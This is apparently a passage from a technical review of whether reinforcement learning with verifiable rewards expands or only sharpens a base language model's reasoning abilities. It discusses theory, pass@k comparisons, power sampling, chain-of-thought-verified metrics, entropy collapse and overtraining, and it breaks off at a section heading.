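Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several popular algorithms each maximise the average of h(s(x)) over a collection of questions. Here s(x) is the current policy's chance of answering question x correctly, and h is an increasing function that depends on the algorithm. For plain REINFORCE, the classic policy-gradient method, h(s) is s. For fine-tuning on only the correct samples, it is close to log s, and for GRPO it is close to the arcsine of √s.

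The slope of h determines how much weight a question gets. At a success rate of 0.001, the slope is 1 for REINFORCE, 1,000 for the logarithm and about 32 for GRPO (taking h as 2 arcsin √s). These values are for very large groups, where dividing by the standard deviation strongly favours hard questions. With eight samples per question, Davis and Recht's exact formulas give maximum weights of 8 for fine-tuning on correct samples and about 2.6 for GRPO. The weights are limited because a small group rarely contains a rare success, and the advantage of a lone success among eight is only √7.

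Their analysis assumes rewards of 0 or 1 and fresh samples from the current policy, and it leaves out clipping and the KL penalty. They conclude that the base model must already perform non-trivially. If neither the model nor the engineer can produce correct answers, there are none to fine-tune on, and refining the algorithm doesn't help. This requirement doesn't limit how well the trained model can eventually perform, because for a sufficiently flexible network, the best policy under every choice of h answers every training question correctly every time.

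Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, come closer to a quantitative limit. They define the coverage coefficient as the largest ratio, over all questions and responses, between the probability that the ideal penalised policy gives a response and the probability that the starting policy gives it:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \sup_{x,\,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}$$

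Informally, this is how many responses a trainer must draw from the starting model before a high reward turns up by chance. (The word "coverage" has a different meaning here from the share of problems a model solves.) Their theorem concerns any algorithm that has to cope with coefficients up to some value C\*. Such an algorithm must either check the rewards of at least an eighth of all possible responses or draw a number of samples of at least the order of

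$$\min\left\{ e^{\beta^2 d/2},\; e^{1/(2\beta)},\; C^\star \right\}$$

where d is the number of adjustable parameters. When β is small and d is large, C\* is the smallest of the three, and the cost of learning grows in proportion to how rare the good response was.

The proof uses a worst case with a single question and one hidden response that earns the high reward. The learner can access the model only by drawing samples. It can search blindly through parameter settings or keep sampling from the starting model until the response appears. The policy is very simple. Each response has fixed features and training adjusts only the weights on them, as it would in a network with every layer frozen except the last.

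Even under these assumptions, the limit applies to computation. Foster and colleagues show that the number of reward checks need not depend on coverage. Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, draws many responses from the starting model but submits only the informative ones for checking. This would matter more where checking is expensive, as with human graders, than in RLVR, where generating the rollouts usually takes most of the compute.

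They also find that exploring step by step can take much less computation than sampling whole responses. Under an additional assumption about what the policy can represent, the relevant coefficient becomes the one for a single token or short passage. In the earlier example of 200 decisions, each right with probability 0.95, a policy that always succeeded would give the full solution about 28,500 times its starting probability, but each correct decision only about 1.05 times. To benefit from this, the trainer must return to a partly finished solution and try different continuations, which standard GRPO does not do.

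### Problems share weights

An RL update on one problem changes the policy's behaviour on others, because the same weights produce the responses to all problems. The argument for a ceiling on RL is that RL can only reinforce what the policy samples, so it cannot teach the model to solve a hard problem if the starting model almost never samples a solution. This would be sound if each problem had a separate policy that never changed until it produced a success.

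In the 200-decision example, suppose the training set also contains easy problems that need only ten decisions of the same kind. At 0.95 per decision, the policy solves an easy problem 60% of the time, so nearly every group of eight is informative. It solves the hard, 200-decision problem about 3.5 times in 100,000, and fewer than three groups in 10,000 contain a success. Suppose that training on the easy problems alone then raises the probability of each decision to 0.99. The hard problem's success rate rises to 13%, and 68% of its groups become informative, even though the policy had not sampled a correct solution to it before.

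*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proves that a version of this happens in a small transformer. A problem of length L requires the model to apply L operations in sequence, and the model is rewarded only for reporting the correct final state. If all the problems are long, the gradient at the start of training is exponentially small in L, and the policy is stuck. A training set of mixed lengths lets the policy learn the short problems first, which makes slightly longer ones learnable. Progress is steady when each length is only a modest multiple of the one before, but when the gaps are large, it stalls for long periods and then jumps.

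The same pattern appeared in models trained on multiplication with numbers of different lengths. Models progressed steadily when the training set had a smooth range of lengths. When the lengths were widely spaced, models failed to solve the longer problems for long periods, in some cases for the whole run.

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves a related result for single-layer transformers that must follow a path through a graph. With enough short training examples, RL that rewards only final answers teaches the model to move from one node to the next, and this procedure also works on longer paths than those in training. As the share of short examples goes to zero, learning becomes infeasible.

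Both proofs depend on strong simplifications. Huang and colleagues build the single operation into the network in advance, so RL only has to learn which operation to apply next. The tasks also repeat one kind of step, so practice on a short problem trains the same skill that a long one requires. Experiments on combining known skills test whether something similar happens in more realistic models.

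The puzzle experiments provide evidence from training runs that did not have the skill built in by hand. Of the 210 runs that Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues analysed, 138 did not learn to switch tools on any of the nine test obstacles, 53 learned to switch on all nine, and 19 learned to switch on some. In one run, the policy never tried the alternative tool on one of the obstacles during RL, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points, because successes on other obstacles had reinforced a general rule of trying the other tool after the usual one fails. The starting model already followed that rule occasionally, so RL was still sharpening an existing strategy, but it also extended the strategy to an obstacle where the rule had never succeeded during training.

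They also found that successes early in a run make later ones more likely. Nine in ten seeds learned the switch in one continuous run, but only three in ten did when the same amount of training was split into eight runs that each began from the starting model. The eight runs draw as many rollouts in total, but each loses the progress made in the one before. Predicting what an RL run can find by drawing the same number of samples from the starting model has the same weakness, because the model doesn't learn from its successes between samples.

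Because a model uses the same weights for different inputs, RL on some inputs can also make it perform worse on others. Barzdukas and colleagues fine-tuned a small Gemma model to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters, each about half the time. "Alice" answers correctly when the question is labelled A and refuses when it is labelled B, and "Bob" does the reverse. RL on questions labelled A made the model answer as Alice almost always. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, but its accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero, although RL had never used that label. The researchers had deliberately trained the model to play both characters, so the result shows that such transfer is possible but gives little evidence of how common it is.

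Training on easy problems can help a policy solve a hard one if both require the skill the policy needs to improve. Practice on simpler algebra would probably make the calculus solution to the square-root problem more reliable, because both need the same careful manipulation, but it might never call for drawing a triangle. RL can make drawing triangles common only if the training set includes a problem that the policy occasionally solves with triangles and seldom solves any other way.

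## Evidence that the starting model already covers what training reveals

The simplest test of the sharpening claim is to give the starting model many attempts at each problem and see whether it solves everything the trained model solves. Yue and colleagues ran this test on mathematics, programming and problems that include images. Later studies repeated the test with more questions and attempts, while critics asked whether a correct answer on the thousandth attempt shows any ability.

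### Curves that cross

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions that other groups had trained by RL and released. The base models were Llama-3.1-8B, three sizes of Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Most of the trained versions came from SimpleRL-Zoo, a project that ran GRPO on school and competition problems and rewarded only correct answers. The other two were Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, which score well on the AIME. (DAPO is a variant of GRPO that, among other changes, keeps sampling until each group contains both successes and failures.)

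Both models in a pair received the same prompt and sampled at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, with a limit of 16,384 tokens per response. Each model had 128 attempts per problem on most of the larger benchmarks and 1,024 on small ones such as AIME 2024.

With one attempt per question, the trained models did better. On AIME 2024, Oat-Zero and DAPO scored nearly 30 percentage points higher than their base models. But the base models gained more from extra attempts and overtook the trained models after tens or hundreds of them. On Minerva, a set of 272 science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points, or roughly 25 questions, at 128 attempts.

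Success rates on individual problems explain the crossing. RL increased the number of Minerva questions that the 7-billion-parameter model solved on nearly every attempt and reduced the number it solved on only 10% or 20% of attempts. It also increased the number it never solved. A question with a 10% success rate already gets almost full credit under pass@128, so raising that rate to 100% adds very little, but lowering it to zero removes all the credit.

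The same crossing appeared in the other two areas. For programming, Yue and colleagues tested DeepCoder-14B and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that the Code-R1 project had trained on 12,000 coding problems. For images, they trained a Qwen vision-language model on geometry problems and tested it on mathematics questions with pictures. They left out multiple-choice questions because the answers are easy to guess.

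### Matching the questions

Pass@k curves don't show whether two models solve the same problems, so Yue and colleagues also listed the problems that each 7-billion-parameter model solved. On AIME 2024, the starting model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On about 50 consecutive problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had not solved.

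These numbers are too small to establish that RL made the models lose any ability. If two equally able models differed on four problems, the same model would have solved all four about one time in eight. The lists are stronger evidence that RL added very little, since the trained models solved only one new problem across both sets.

Wu and colleagues compared models on up to 3,404 questions in the autumn 2026 version of their study. For most models, they allowed 4,096 or 8,192 attempts per question in mathematics, and 1,024 or 2,048 in other subjects, which included factual recall, science, logic and programming. The table below lists expansion as questions gained and shrinkage as questions lost. It also counts preserved questions, which both models solved at least once, and unsolved questions, which neither solved.

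| Trained model | Preserved | Gained | Lost | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B (mathematics only, 256 attempts) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |
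| Open Vision Reasoner 7B (mathematics with images) | 781 | 3 | 4 | 516 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. Chance can't explain the difference for ProRL, an unusually long RL run by Nvidia. If the 223 questions that changed status in version 2 had been equally likely to be gained or lost, about 112 would have been losses, give or take 7 or 8. Wu and colleagues counted 175. (Four of these researchers also worked on ProRL, so they had little reason to make it look bad.) Chance could easily explain the much smaller differences for Phi-4, OLMo-2 and the vision model.

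The raw counts also make gains look rarer than they were, because the starting models left few questions unsolved. ProRL's starting model had solved 2,563 of the 3,404 questions. Version 2 solved 48 (5.7%) of the remaining 841, but no longer solved 6.8% of those its starting model had solved. Of the 48 gains, 39 were on questions outside mathematics, which left the starting model more room to improve.

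ProRL, AceReason-Nemotron and Skywork-OR1 all started from Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so the small number of gains in those rows is evidence about adding a second round of RL. Yue and colleagues' mathematics results are better evidence about RL on a plain base model, although they cover fewer questions and attempts.

### Would the base model write the same solutions?

Solving the same problems doesn't require solving them in the same way. Yue and colleagues therefore measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions. They used perplexity, which for a response of T tokens is

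$$\text{PPL} = \left(p_1\, p_2 \cdots p_T\right)^{-1/T}$$

where p₁ to p_T are the base model's probabilities for the tokens in turn, each given the question and the tokens before it. A perplexity of 1 would mean that the base model was certain of every token, and higher values mean that the text is less likely.

Yue and colleagues sampled 16 responses from Qwen2.5-7B and 16 from its RL-trained version for each problem. Under the base model, the trained model's responses had perplexities matching the lower end of the range for the base model's responses, so they resembled the responses the base model was most likely to write. They concluded that the trained model's reasoning paths were already in the base model's distribution.

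This is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. The test used only two AIME problems, and perplexity averages over all tokens, which can hide a single unlikely step. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on one token to which the base model gives a probability of one in a million. That token multiplies the perplexity by the thousandth root of a million, about 1.014, so a perplexity of 1.20 would rise only to 1.22. The difference would be hard to see on a plot, yet the base model would need around a million attempts to take that step. The test does suggest that RL left the general character of the solutions unchanged.

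### Six algorithms with similar results

The released models differ in their training data and recipes, so Yue and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems with six RL algorithms: PPO, GRPO, RLOO, Reinforce++, ReMax and DAPO. On 821 held-out problems from the same source, the base model solved 10.2% with one attempt, while the trained models solved between 23.8% and 28.1%. With 256 attempts, the base model solved 69.1%.

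Yue and colleagues define the sampling efficiency gap as the difference between the base model's pass@256 and a trained model's pass@1. In their detailed results, the gap ranged from 41 to 45 points across six algorithms. They treat the base model's pass@256 as an upper bound and conclude that all six algorithms are far from making full use of what the base model can do. Treating it as an upper bound assumes the sharpening claim, but the narrow range does show that changing the algorithm made little difference.

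In the same results, the base model does not always overtake the trained models as the number of attempts grows. With 256 attempts, three of the six trained models did slightly better than the base model on the held-out problems. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, all six beat the base model, scoring between 96.4% and 97.4% against its 96.2%. These differences amount to a handful of problems, but the base model had not overtaken these models. The curves crossed when GRPO training continued. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on the held-out problems rose from 25.1% to 28.3%, while pass@256 fell from 68.3% to 63.9%. On MATH500, pass@256 dropped from 97.2% to 95.4%, below the base model. Whether the base model comes out ahead can therefore depend on the length of the RL run as well as the number of attempts.

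### Learning from worked solutions

SFT and distillation don't depend on a model's own samples. In Yue and colleagues' tests, the Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 outperformed its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every number of attempts. Oat-Zero, which was trained with RL on the same base model, eventually fell behind it as the number of attempts grew. But the two methods had very different inputs, since the distilled model learned from a far larger model and from a different set of problems than Oat-Zero.

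Wu and colleagues made a closer comparison by training two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset, DeepMath-103K, one with SFT and the other with DAPO. They then allowed 256 attempts per question. The three largest of their six benchmarks gave these results:

| Benchmark | SFT gained | SFT lost | DAPO gained | DAPO lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 15 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Minerva | 28 | 18 | 12 | 34 |
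| OlympiadBench | 49 | 25 | 25 | 61 |

SFT gained about twice as many questions as it lost, while DAPO lost more than twice as many as it gained. On AIME 2024 and 2025, which have only 30 problems each, both methods kept or slightly increased the number solved.

DAPO often did better than SFT with a single attempt. It solved 85.0% of MATH500 problems, compared with 78.2% for SFT, and 40.8% of Minerva problems, compared with 36.0%. SFT overtook DAPO as the number of attempts grew, and at the largest number it solved 66.9% of Minerva problems, compared with 55.1% for DAPO.

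As expected, SFT brought more questions within reach than DAPO, since it trains on worked solutions and DAPO uses only a reward for the final answer. SFT's gains show that Qwen2.5-Math-7B still had room to improve, so a lack of room can't explain DAPO's smaller gains. SFT also lost 45 questions across the three benchmarks, so some loss of coverage also happens outside RL.

### Sharpening without any training

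If RL only sharpens the base model's distribution, a program should be able to get similar results by sharpening the distribution directly. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this idea by sampling from the power distribution:

$$p_\alpha(x) = \frac{p(x)^\alpha}{\sum_{x'} p(x')^\alpha}$$

Here p(x) is the base model's probability of writing the whole response x. They set α to 4, so a response that is twice as likely as another under the base model becomes 16 times as likely as the other.

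The formula for the power distribution contains no reward. It favours likely responses whether they are right or wrong, unlike the ideal RL solution, which favours correct responses and so needs a verifier to identify them. The power distribution can therefore improve a model's accuracy only if the model's most likely responses also tend to be correct.

Lowering the temperature also favours likely text, but it sharpens each token choice separately. Suppose a model can open a solution in two ways. Opening A has a probability of 40% and one possible continuation. Opening B has a probability of 60% and three possible continuations, each with an overall probability of 20%. At a temperature of 1/4, sampling weights A by 0.4⁴ and B by 0.6⁴, so it picks A 16% of the time. The power distribution with α = 4 gives A the same weight but weights B by three times 0.2⁴, so it picks A 84% of the time, because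 A leads to the single most likely complete response.

The difficulty is that the denominator in the formula sums over every possible response. Karan and Du avoid calculating it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method that only needs to compare two responses at a time. Their program first writes a block of 192 tokens. It then picks a random position anywhere in the text so far and rewrites everything from that position to the end of the block. It keeps the new text x′ in place of the old text x with probability

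$$\min\left\{1,\; \left(\frac{p(x')}{p(x)}\right)^{\alpha} \frac{q(x \mid x')}{q(x' \mid x)}\right\}$$

where q(x′ | x) is the chance that rewriting x would produce x′. The second fraction corrects for the fact that the rewriting procedure produces some texts more readily than others. After ten such rewrites, the program adds the next block and repeats the process until the response ends. Given enough rewrites, this would sample exactly from the power distribution, and ten give an approximation.

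Karan and Du compared this method with GRPO training on the MATH training problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with one final response on MATH500 and HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

| Model and benchmark | Standard sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
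| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

For the two Qwen models, power sampling achieved about 86% of the improvement that GRPO made on MATH500. Low-temperature sampling alone achieved more than half of it. Power sampling did better than GRPO on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, but the GRPO models had been trained only on mathematics. Power sampling outperformed GRPO by the most on Phi-3.5-mini, but this is weak evidence because GRPO barely improved that model's mathematics and made its programming worse. Phi-3.5-mini is also an instruction-tuned model, not a base model.

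Power sampling avoided the loss of coverage on MATH500. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it solved more problems than GRPO whenever the model had more than one attempt per problem, and with many attempts it solved as many as the base model.

Karan and Du also ran a test similar to the perplexity test, on 500 problems instead of two. They calculated how likely the GRPO-trained model's responses to MATH500 were under the base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and found them concentrated where that likelihood was highest. The likelihoods are again averages over each response, so they could hide the same kind of rare decisive step.

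Power sampling generates about NT/4B times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, where N is the number of rewrites per block, T is the length of the response and B is the block size. With N = 10, B = 192 and an average length of 679 tokens, that is 8.84 times as many. Karan and Du point out that this is roughly the computation needed for one pass of GRPO training over a dataset of the same size, with eight rollouts per problem. But power sampling needs the extra computation for every question, whereas training is done only once. The multiplier also grows with the length of the response, so at 10,000 tokens, a common length for reasoning models, the same settings would generate about 130 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

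Later work has made this sampling more efficient. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a sampler for the same distribution that runs 7 to 40 times faster with comparable accuracy. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that the original method wastes computation by choosing rewriting positions uniformly, because the power distribution differs from the base model's mainly at a few uncertain decision points. Their version concentrates rewrites at those points.

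The evidence that power sampling works is weaker for harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied it to Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME problems. On the 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, it solved 10.0% with one attempt, the same as standard sampling. On the 30 from 2025, it solved 13.75%, compared with 9.58% for standard sampling, but always choosing the most likely token did about as well, at 13.33%. Power sampling also raised the share of responses that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share without a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%. Ten rewrites may be too few for these longer responses, or the base model's most likely responses may be poor on problems this hard.

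Much of RL's benefit on moderately difficult problems can therefore come from favouring responses the base model already makes likely, without reward information. MATH500 is a favourable test for this, since Qwen2.5-7B already solves 96% of its problems within 256 attempts. The AIME results suggest that likelihood is a poorer guide to correctness when correct solutions are rare, which is also when a verifier can help most.

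### Right answers from wrong reasoning

All pass@k comparisons face the objection that a model with enough attempts will sometimes guess the answer. Even blind guessing would produce the right answer to about 64% of AIME problems within 1,024 attempts. A language model can narrow the range first, so its guesses should be better than random. If the base model catches up by guessing, its high pass@k doesn't show that it could already reach the solutions by reasoning.

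Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. An attempt counts only if the final answer is correct and the reasoning is both accurate and complete. The calculation is otherwise the same as for pass@k.

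Wen and colleagues had too many solutions to check by hand, so they used a language model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, to judge each one several times. They calculated the results under three rules, which required at least one, a majority, or all of the verdicts to be favourable. They also checked some of the model's verdicts on difficult problems by hand.

With up to 1,024 attempts, the base model Qwen2.5-32B caught up with its RL-trained version, DAPO-Qwen-32B, under ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found. Under CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed well ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every number of attempts. The difference was clearest on AIME 2025, which came out after the base model's training data ended, so the base model could not have memorised its answers.

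The other benchmarks gave less support to the objection. On MATH500 and AMC 2023, the base model reached correct reasoning within a few attempts, leaving little for RL to improve. On Minerva, RL brought no improvement even under the stricter measure. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because DAPO's training data contained only mathematics problems with whole-number answers, while Minerva includes many physics questions with answers in other forms.

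They also explain how a reward for answers alone can improve reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer with probability a, and flawed reasoning with a lower probability b. If a share p of rollouts contains sound reasoning, then in a large GRPO group the average advantages are

$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-p)(a-b)}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{flawed: } -\frac{p\,(a-b)}{\sigma}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With p = 0.2, a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, sound reasoning gets an average advantage of about +1.46 and flawed reasoning about −0.36. GRPO therefore favours sound reasoning on average, although any single lucky guess still earns the full reward. Wen and colleagues saw the effect of those guesses when they reproduced DAPO's training. Late in the run, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of the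 correct answers still came with flawed reasoning.

This argument is compatible with sharpening, because its premise is that the model already reasons soundly some of the time and its conclusion is that RL would make it do so more often. The AIME results do challenge Yue and colleagues, because the trained model reached sound solutions to problems that the base model, in 1,024 attempts, had answered correctly only by luck or not at all. If the judge is reliable, this counts as expansion at that number of attempts.

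The judge may reject short, otherwise sound base-model solutions that skip steps, since Wen and colleagues require complete reasoning. This would exaggerate the trained model's lead. The judge may also accept flawed solutions, which would hide part of the lead. If the base model guessed the right answer to a problem 20 times and the judge accepted 5% of flawed solutions, the problem would have a 64% chance of counting as solved. Requiring every verdict to be favourable makes the judge less likely to accept flawed solutions but more likely to reject sound ones.

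### Solutions that are hard to guess

Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and read some of the solutions themselves. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, they looked at problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model and the trained model each solved 25 such problems. At least one solution was valid for 24 of the base model's problems and 23 of the trained model's.

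For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that looked easy to guess. They had the base model answer without reasoning and dropped any problem it got right occasionally, but less than 5% of the time. The pass@k curves for the remaining 18 of the 30 problems followed much the same pattern as before. Among the hardest of these, the base model had valid solutions to five out of six, leaving aside one unclear case, and the trained model had valid solutions to four out of six.

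These checks show that the base model's rare successes are not all guesses, but the checks cover very few AIME problems, and their results depend on what the reader accepts as valid reasoning. One of the base-model solutions that Yue and colleagues print as correct contains two arithmetic errors. The task is to find how many townspeople own all four of a ring, golf clubs, a spade and candy, given how many own each. After two failed attempts, the model uses the right counting formula, but it adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, so it still reaches the correct answer, 73.

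A strict judge would reject that solution, but it still supports Yue and colleagues on the question of strategies, because the base model chose the right procedure and failed only at carrying it out. If RL only made the arithmetic reliable, CoT-Pass@K would rise without the model learning a new strategy.

Programming problems give clearer evidence because a guessed program will almost never pass a whole set of tests. Yue and colleagues found the same crossing curves on these problems. Wen and colleagues cite a conflicting report on AceReason-Nemotron, in which the trained model kept a lead on version 6 of LiveCodeBench at up to 1,024 attempts. When Wu and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter version with 2,048 attempts, the lead disappeared. The trained and starting models solved 82 of the 131 problems in common, the trained model alone solved one more, and the starting model alone solved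 two more. Lucky guesses can't explain why the starting model kept up, but it had been distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and was not a plain base model.

In these studies of released models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, the starting model could usually find a correct answer wherever the trained model did, given between a hundred and several thousand attempts. The programming results and hand-checked solutions make it unlikely that guessing explains most of this. Researchers still dispute whether a base model can also produce sound reasoning on the hardest competition problems within about a thousand attempts. The studies did not sort solutions by method, so they can't rule out that RL turned a strategy the starting model hardly ever used into the trained model's usual one. None of them tested a model as large as DeepSeek-R1.

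## Why training can narrow the range of problems a model solves

RL rewards only correct answers, yet trained models stop solving some problems they could solve before training. The model learns from a limited number of samples and uses the same weights for every problem, so getting better at one problem can make it worse at another.

### A higher average and lower coverage

Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, a model solves the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 2%. Training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to 0.01%.

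| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| First problem, one attempt | 30% | 90% |
| Second problem, one attempt | 2% | 0.01% |
| Average, one attempt | 16% | 45% |
| First problem, 256 attempts | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Second problem, 256 attempts | 99.4% | 2.5% |
| Average, 256 attempts | 99.7% | 51.3% |

The trained model is far ahead with one attempt, but the starting model overtakes it at seven. Training maximises the average reward, in which a percentage point counts equally on either problem, so gaining 60 points on one and losing 2 on the other is a large improvement. With 256 attempts, the 60-point gain makes almost no difference, because the starting model already solved the first problem, while the 2-point loss makes the second nearly unsolvable.

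### Easier questions gain the most

In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern question by question. They sampled 256 responses to each question from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model and another 256 from an RL-trained version of it. They grouped the questions by how many of the original model's responses were correct.

On the 7,500 MATH training questions, average accuracy rose from 64.0% to 80.9%. Accuracy rose by 36.6 percentage points on questions with 65 to 128 correct responses before RL, and by 24.7 points on those with 17 to 64. It rose by only 0.6 points on questions with one to four correct responses, and by 0.5 points on those with none.

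Kim and colleagues attribute this narrowing to the fact that questions the model rarely solves seldom produce an update. A batch might contain several questions that the model solves about half the time and one that it solves once in 100 attempts. All eight rollouts for the hard question will probably fail, in which case they contribute nothing to the GRPO update. The easier questions then determine how the weights change, and that change can make the model even less likely to solve the hard question.

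The paper's evidence that the model got worse at hard questions is much weaker. Pass@256 on the training questions fell only from 97.2% to 97.1%. Of the 500 test questions, 18 had one to four correct responses before RL, and three of those had none afterward. But an unchanged model would also fail to solve some of the 18 in a fresh set of 256 attempts. It would get no correct responses about 37% of the time on a question with a true success rate of 1 in 256, and about 2% of the time on one with a rate of 4 in 256. If the 18 questions' true success rates were spread evenly over that range, chance alone would account for two or three losses.

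### Entropy and variety

Another common explanation is that RL makes the policy too predictable. Researchers measure this with entropy, which for a single token choice is

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

where pⱼ is the probability of token j. With natural logarithms, two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, a 97-to-3 split gives 0.13, and a certain choice gives zero.

A fall in entropy can lead to further falls, because a more predictable policy writes more similar rollouts, which give RL fewer alternatives to reinforce. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps as the agent stopped exploring. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) attributes such collapses mainly to tokens with positive advantages. It also finds that entropy depends on the clipping threshold, the variety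 of the training data and the use of rollouts from earlier versions of the policy.

Cui and colleagues (2025) found an empirical formula linking entropy to a model's performance R, which *No Free Lunch* (2025) gives as

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

where a and b are constants. Entropy cannot fall below zero, so the formula implies a maximum score of b − a. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.8, for example, the score would be about 44% at an entropy of 0.6 and could never exceed 60%. If the formula holds throughout a run, the model pays for higher scores with variety and eventually has none left to spend. The formula doesn't show that lower entropy causes the higher scores, because a model that has learned the right answer will also be more certain of it.

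Keeping entropy high does not fully solve the problem either. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) argues that too much randomness obscures the learning signal. It reports that Clip-Higher, a looser clipping rule that lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster, prevents entropy collapse, but performance still stalls later.

Yue and colleagues tested whether low entropy alone caused the trained model's loss of coverage. They raised the model's temperature, which makes its outputs more random, until its entropy matched that of the base model at temperature 0.6. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. They concluded that reduced entropy explains only part of the narrowing.

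One likely reason is that a higher temperature makes both useful alternatives and mistakes more common. In the earlier example of 200 decisions, raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1 lowers the chance of a fully correct solution from about 23% to 0.0035%.

Token-level entropy is also a poor measure of the variety of a model's answers. Wu and colleagues sampled 32 responses per question and calculated the average entropy of the token choices. They also calculated the average entropy of the final answers, based on how often each answer appeared among the 32.

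| Model | Token entropy before → after | Answer entropy before → after | Accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 | 54.5% → 65.4% |
| DAPO-32B | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 | 43.0% → 61.3% |

Both models became less certain of individual tokens while their final answers became more alike. This can happen if a model varies its wording or the order of its steps but reaches the same result. In the AceReason and Skywork models, however, entropy fell for both tokens and final answers.

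Lower answer entropy isn't necessarily harmful. Wu and colleagues include wrong answers when they calculate it, so a model that replaced ten different wrong answers with the right one would have lower answer entropy and better coverage. Neither answer entropy nor coverage measures how many different methods a model uses.

### Training on problems the model already solves

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute much of the narrowing to overtraining, which they define as continuing to train on a problem after its contribution to a chosen measure has nearly reached its maximum.

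A problem very early reaches the point where further training on it can hardly improve pass@256. One success in eight rollouts suggests a success rate of 12.5%, at which 256 attempts would almost never all fail. Further training can make success more reliable, but it can also concentrate probability on the solutions the model already favours, or disturb rare solutions to other problems.

Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over the MATH training set, with eight rollouts per problem. After the fifth pass, the success rate on training problems kept rising, from 68.7% to 77.1%, but accuracy on MATH500 levelled off at about 72%. By the end, problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight rollouts made up 64.3% of the training data, up from 16.0%. On two harder benchmarks, Minerva and OlympiadBench, average pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth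 and last passes, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

They then tested the explanation with four separate runs, each of which updated the weights using only problems with a fixed number of successes (zero, one, four or eight) in the current group of eight rollouts. On difficult benchmarks, the zero-success run raised pass@256 above the starting model's, while the other runs tended to lower it, by more as the success count rose. This is direct evidence that the choice of problems affects pass@256, although each result comes from a single run.

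Eight rollouts give only a rough estimate of which problems a model can solve. If a model has a 99% chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts, it will still fail all eight rollouts about 87% of the time. The zero-success run therefore trained on many problems the model could already solve given enough attempts, as well as some it couldn't.

### How a group of failures can teach

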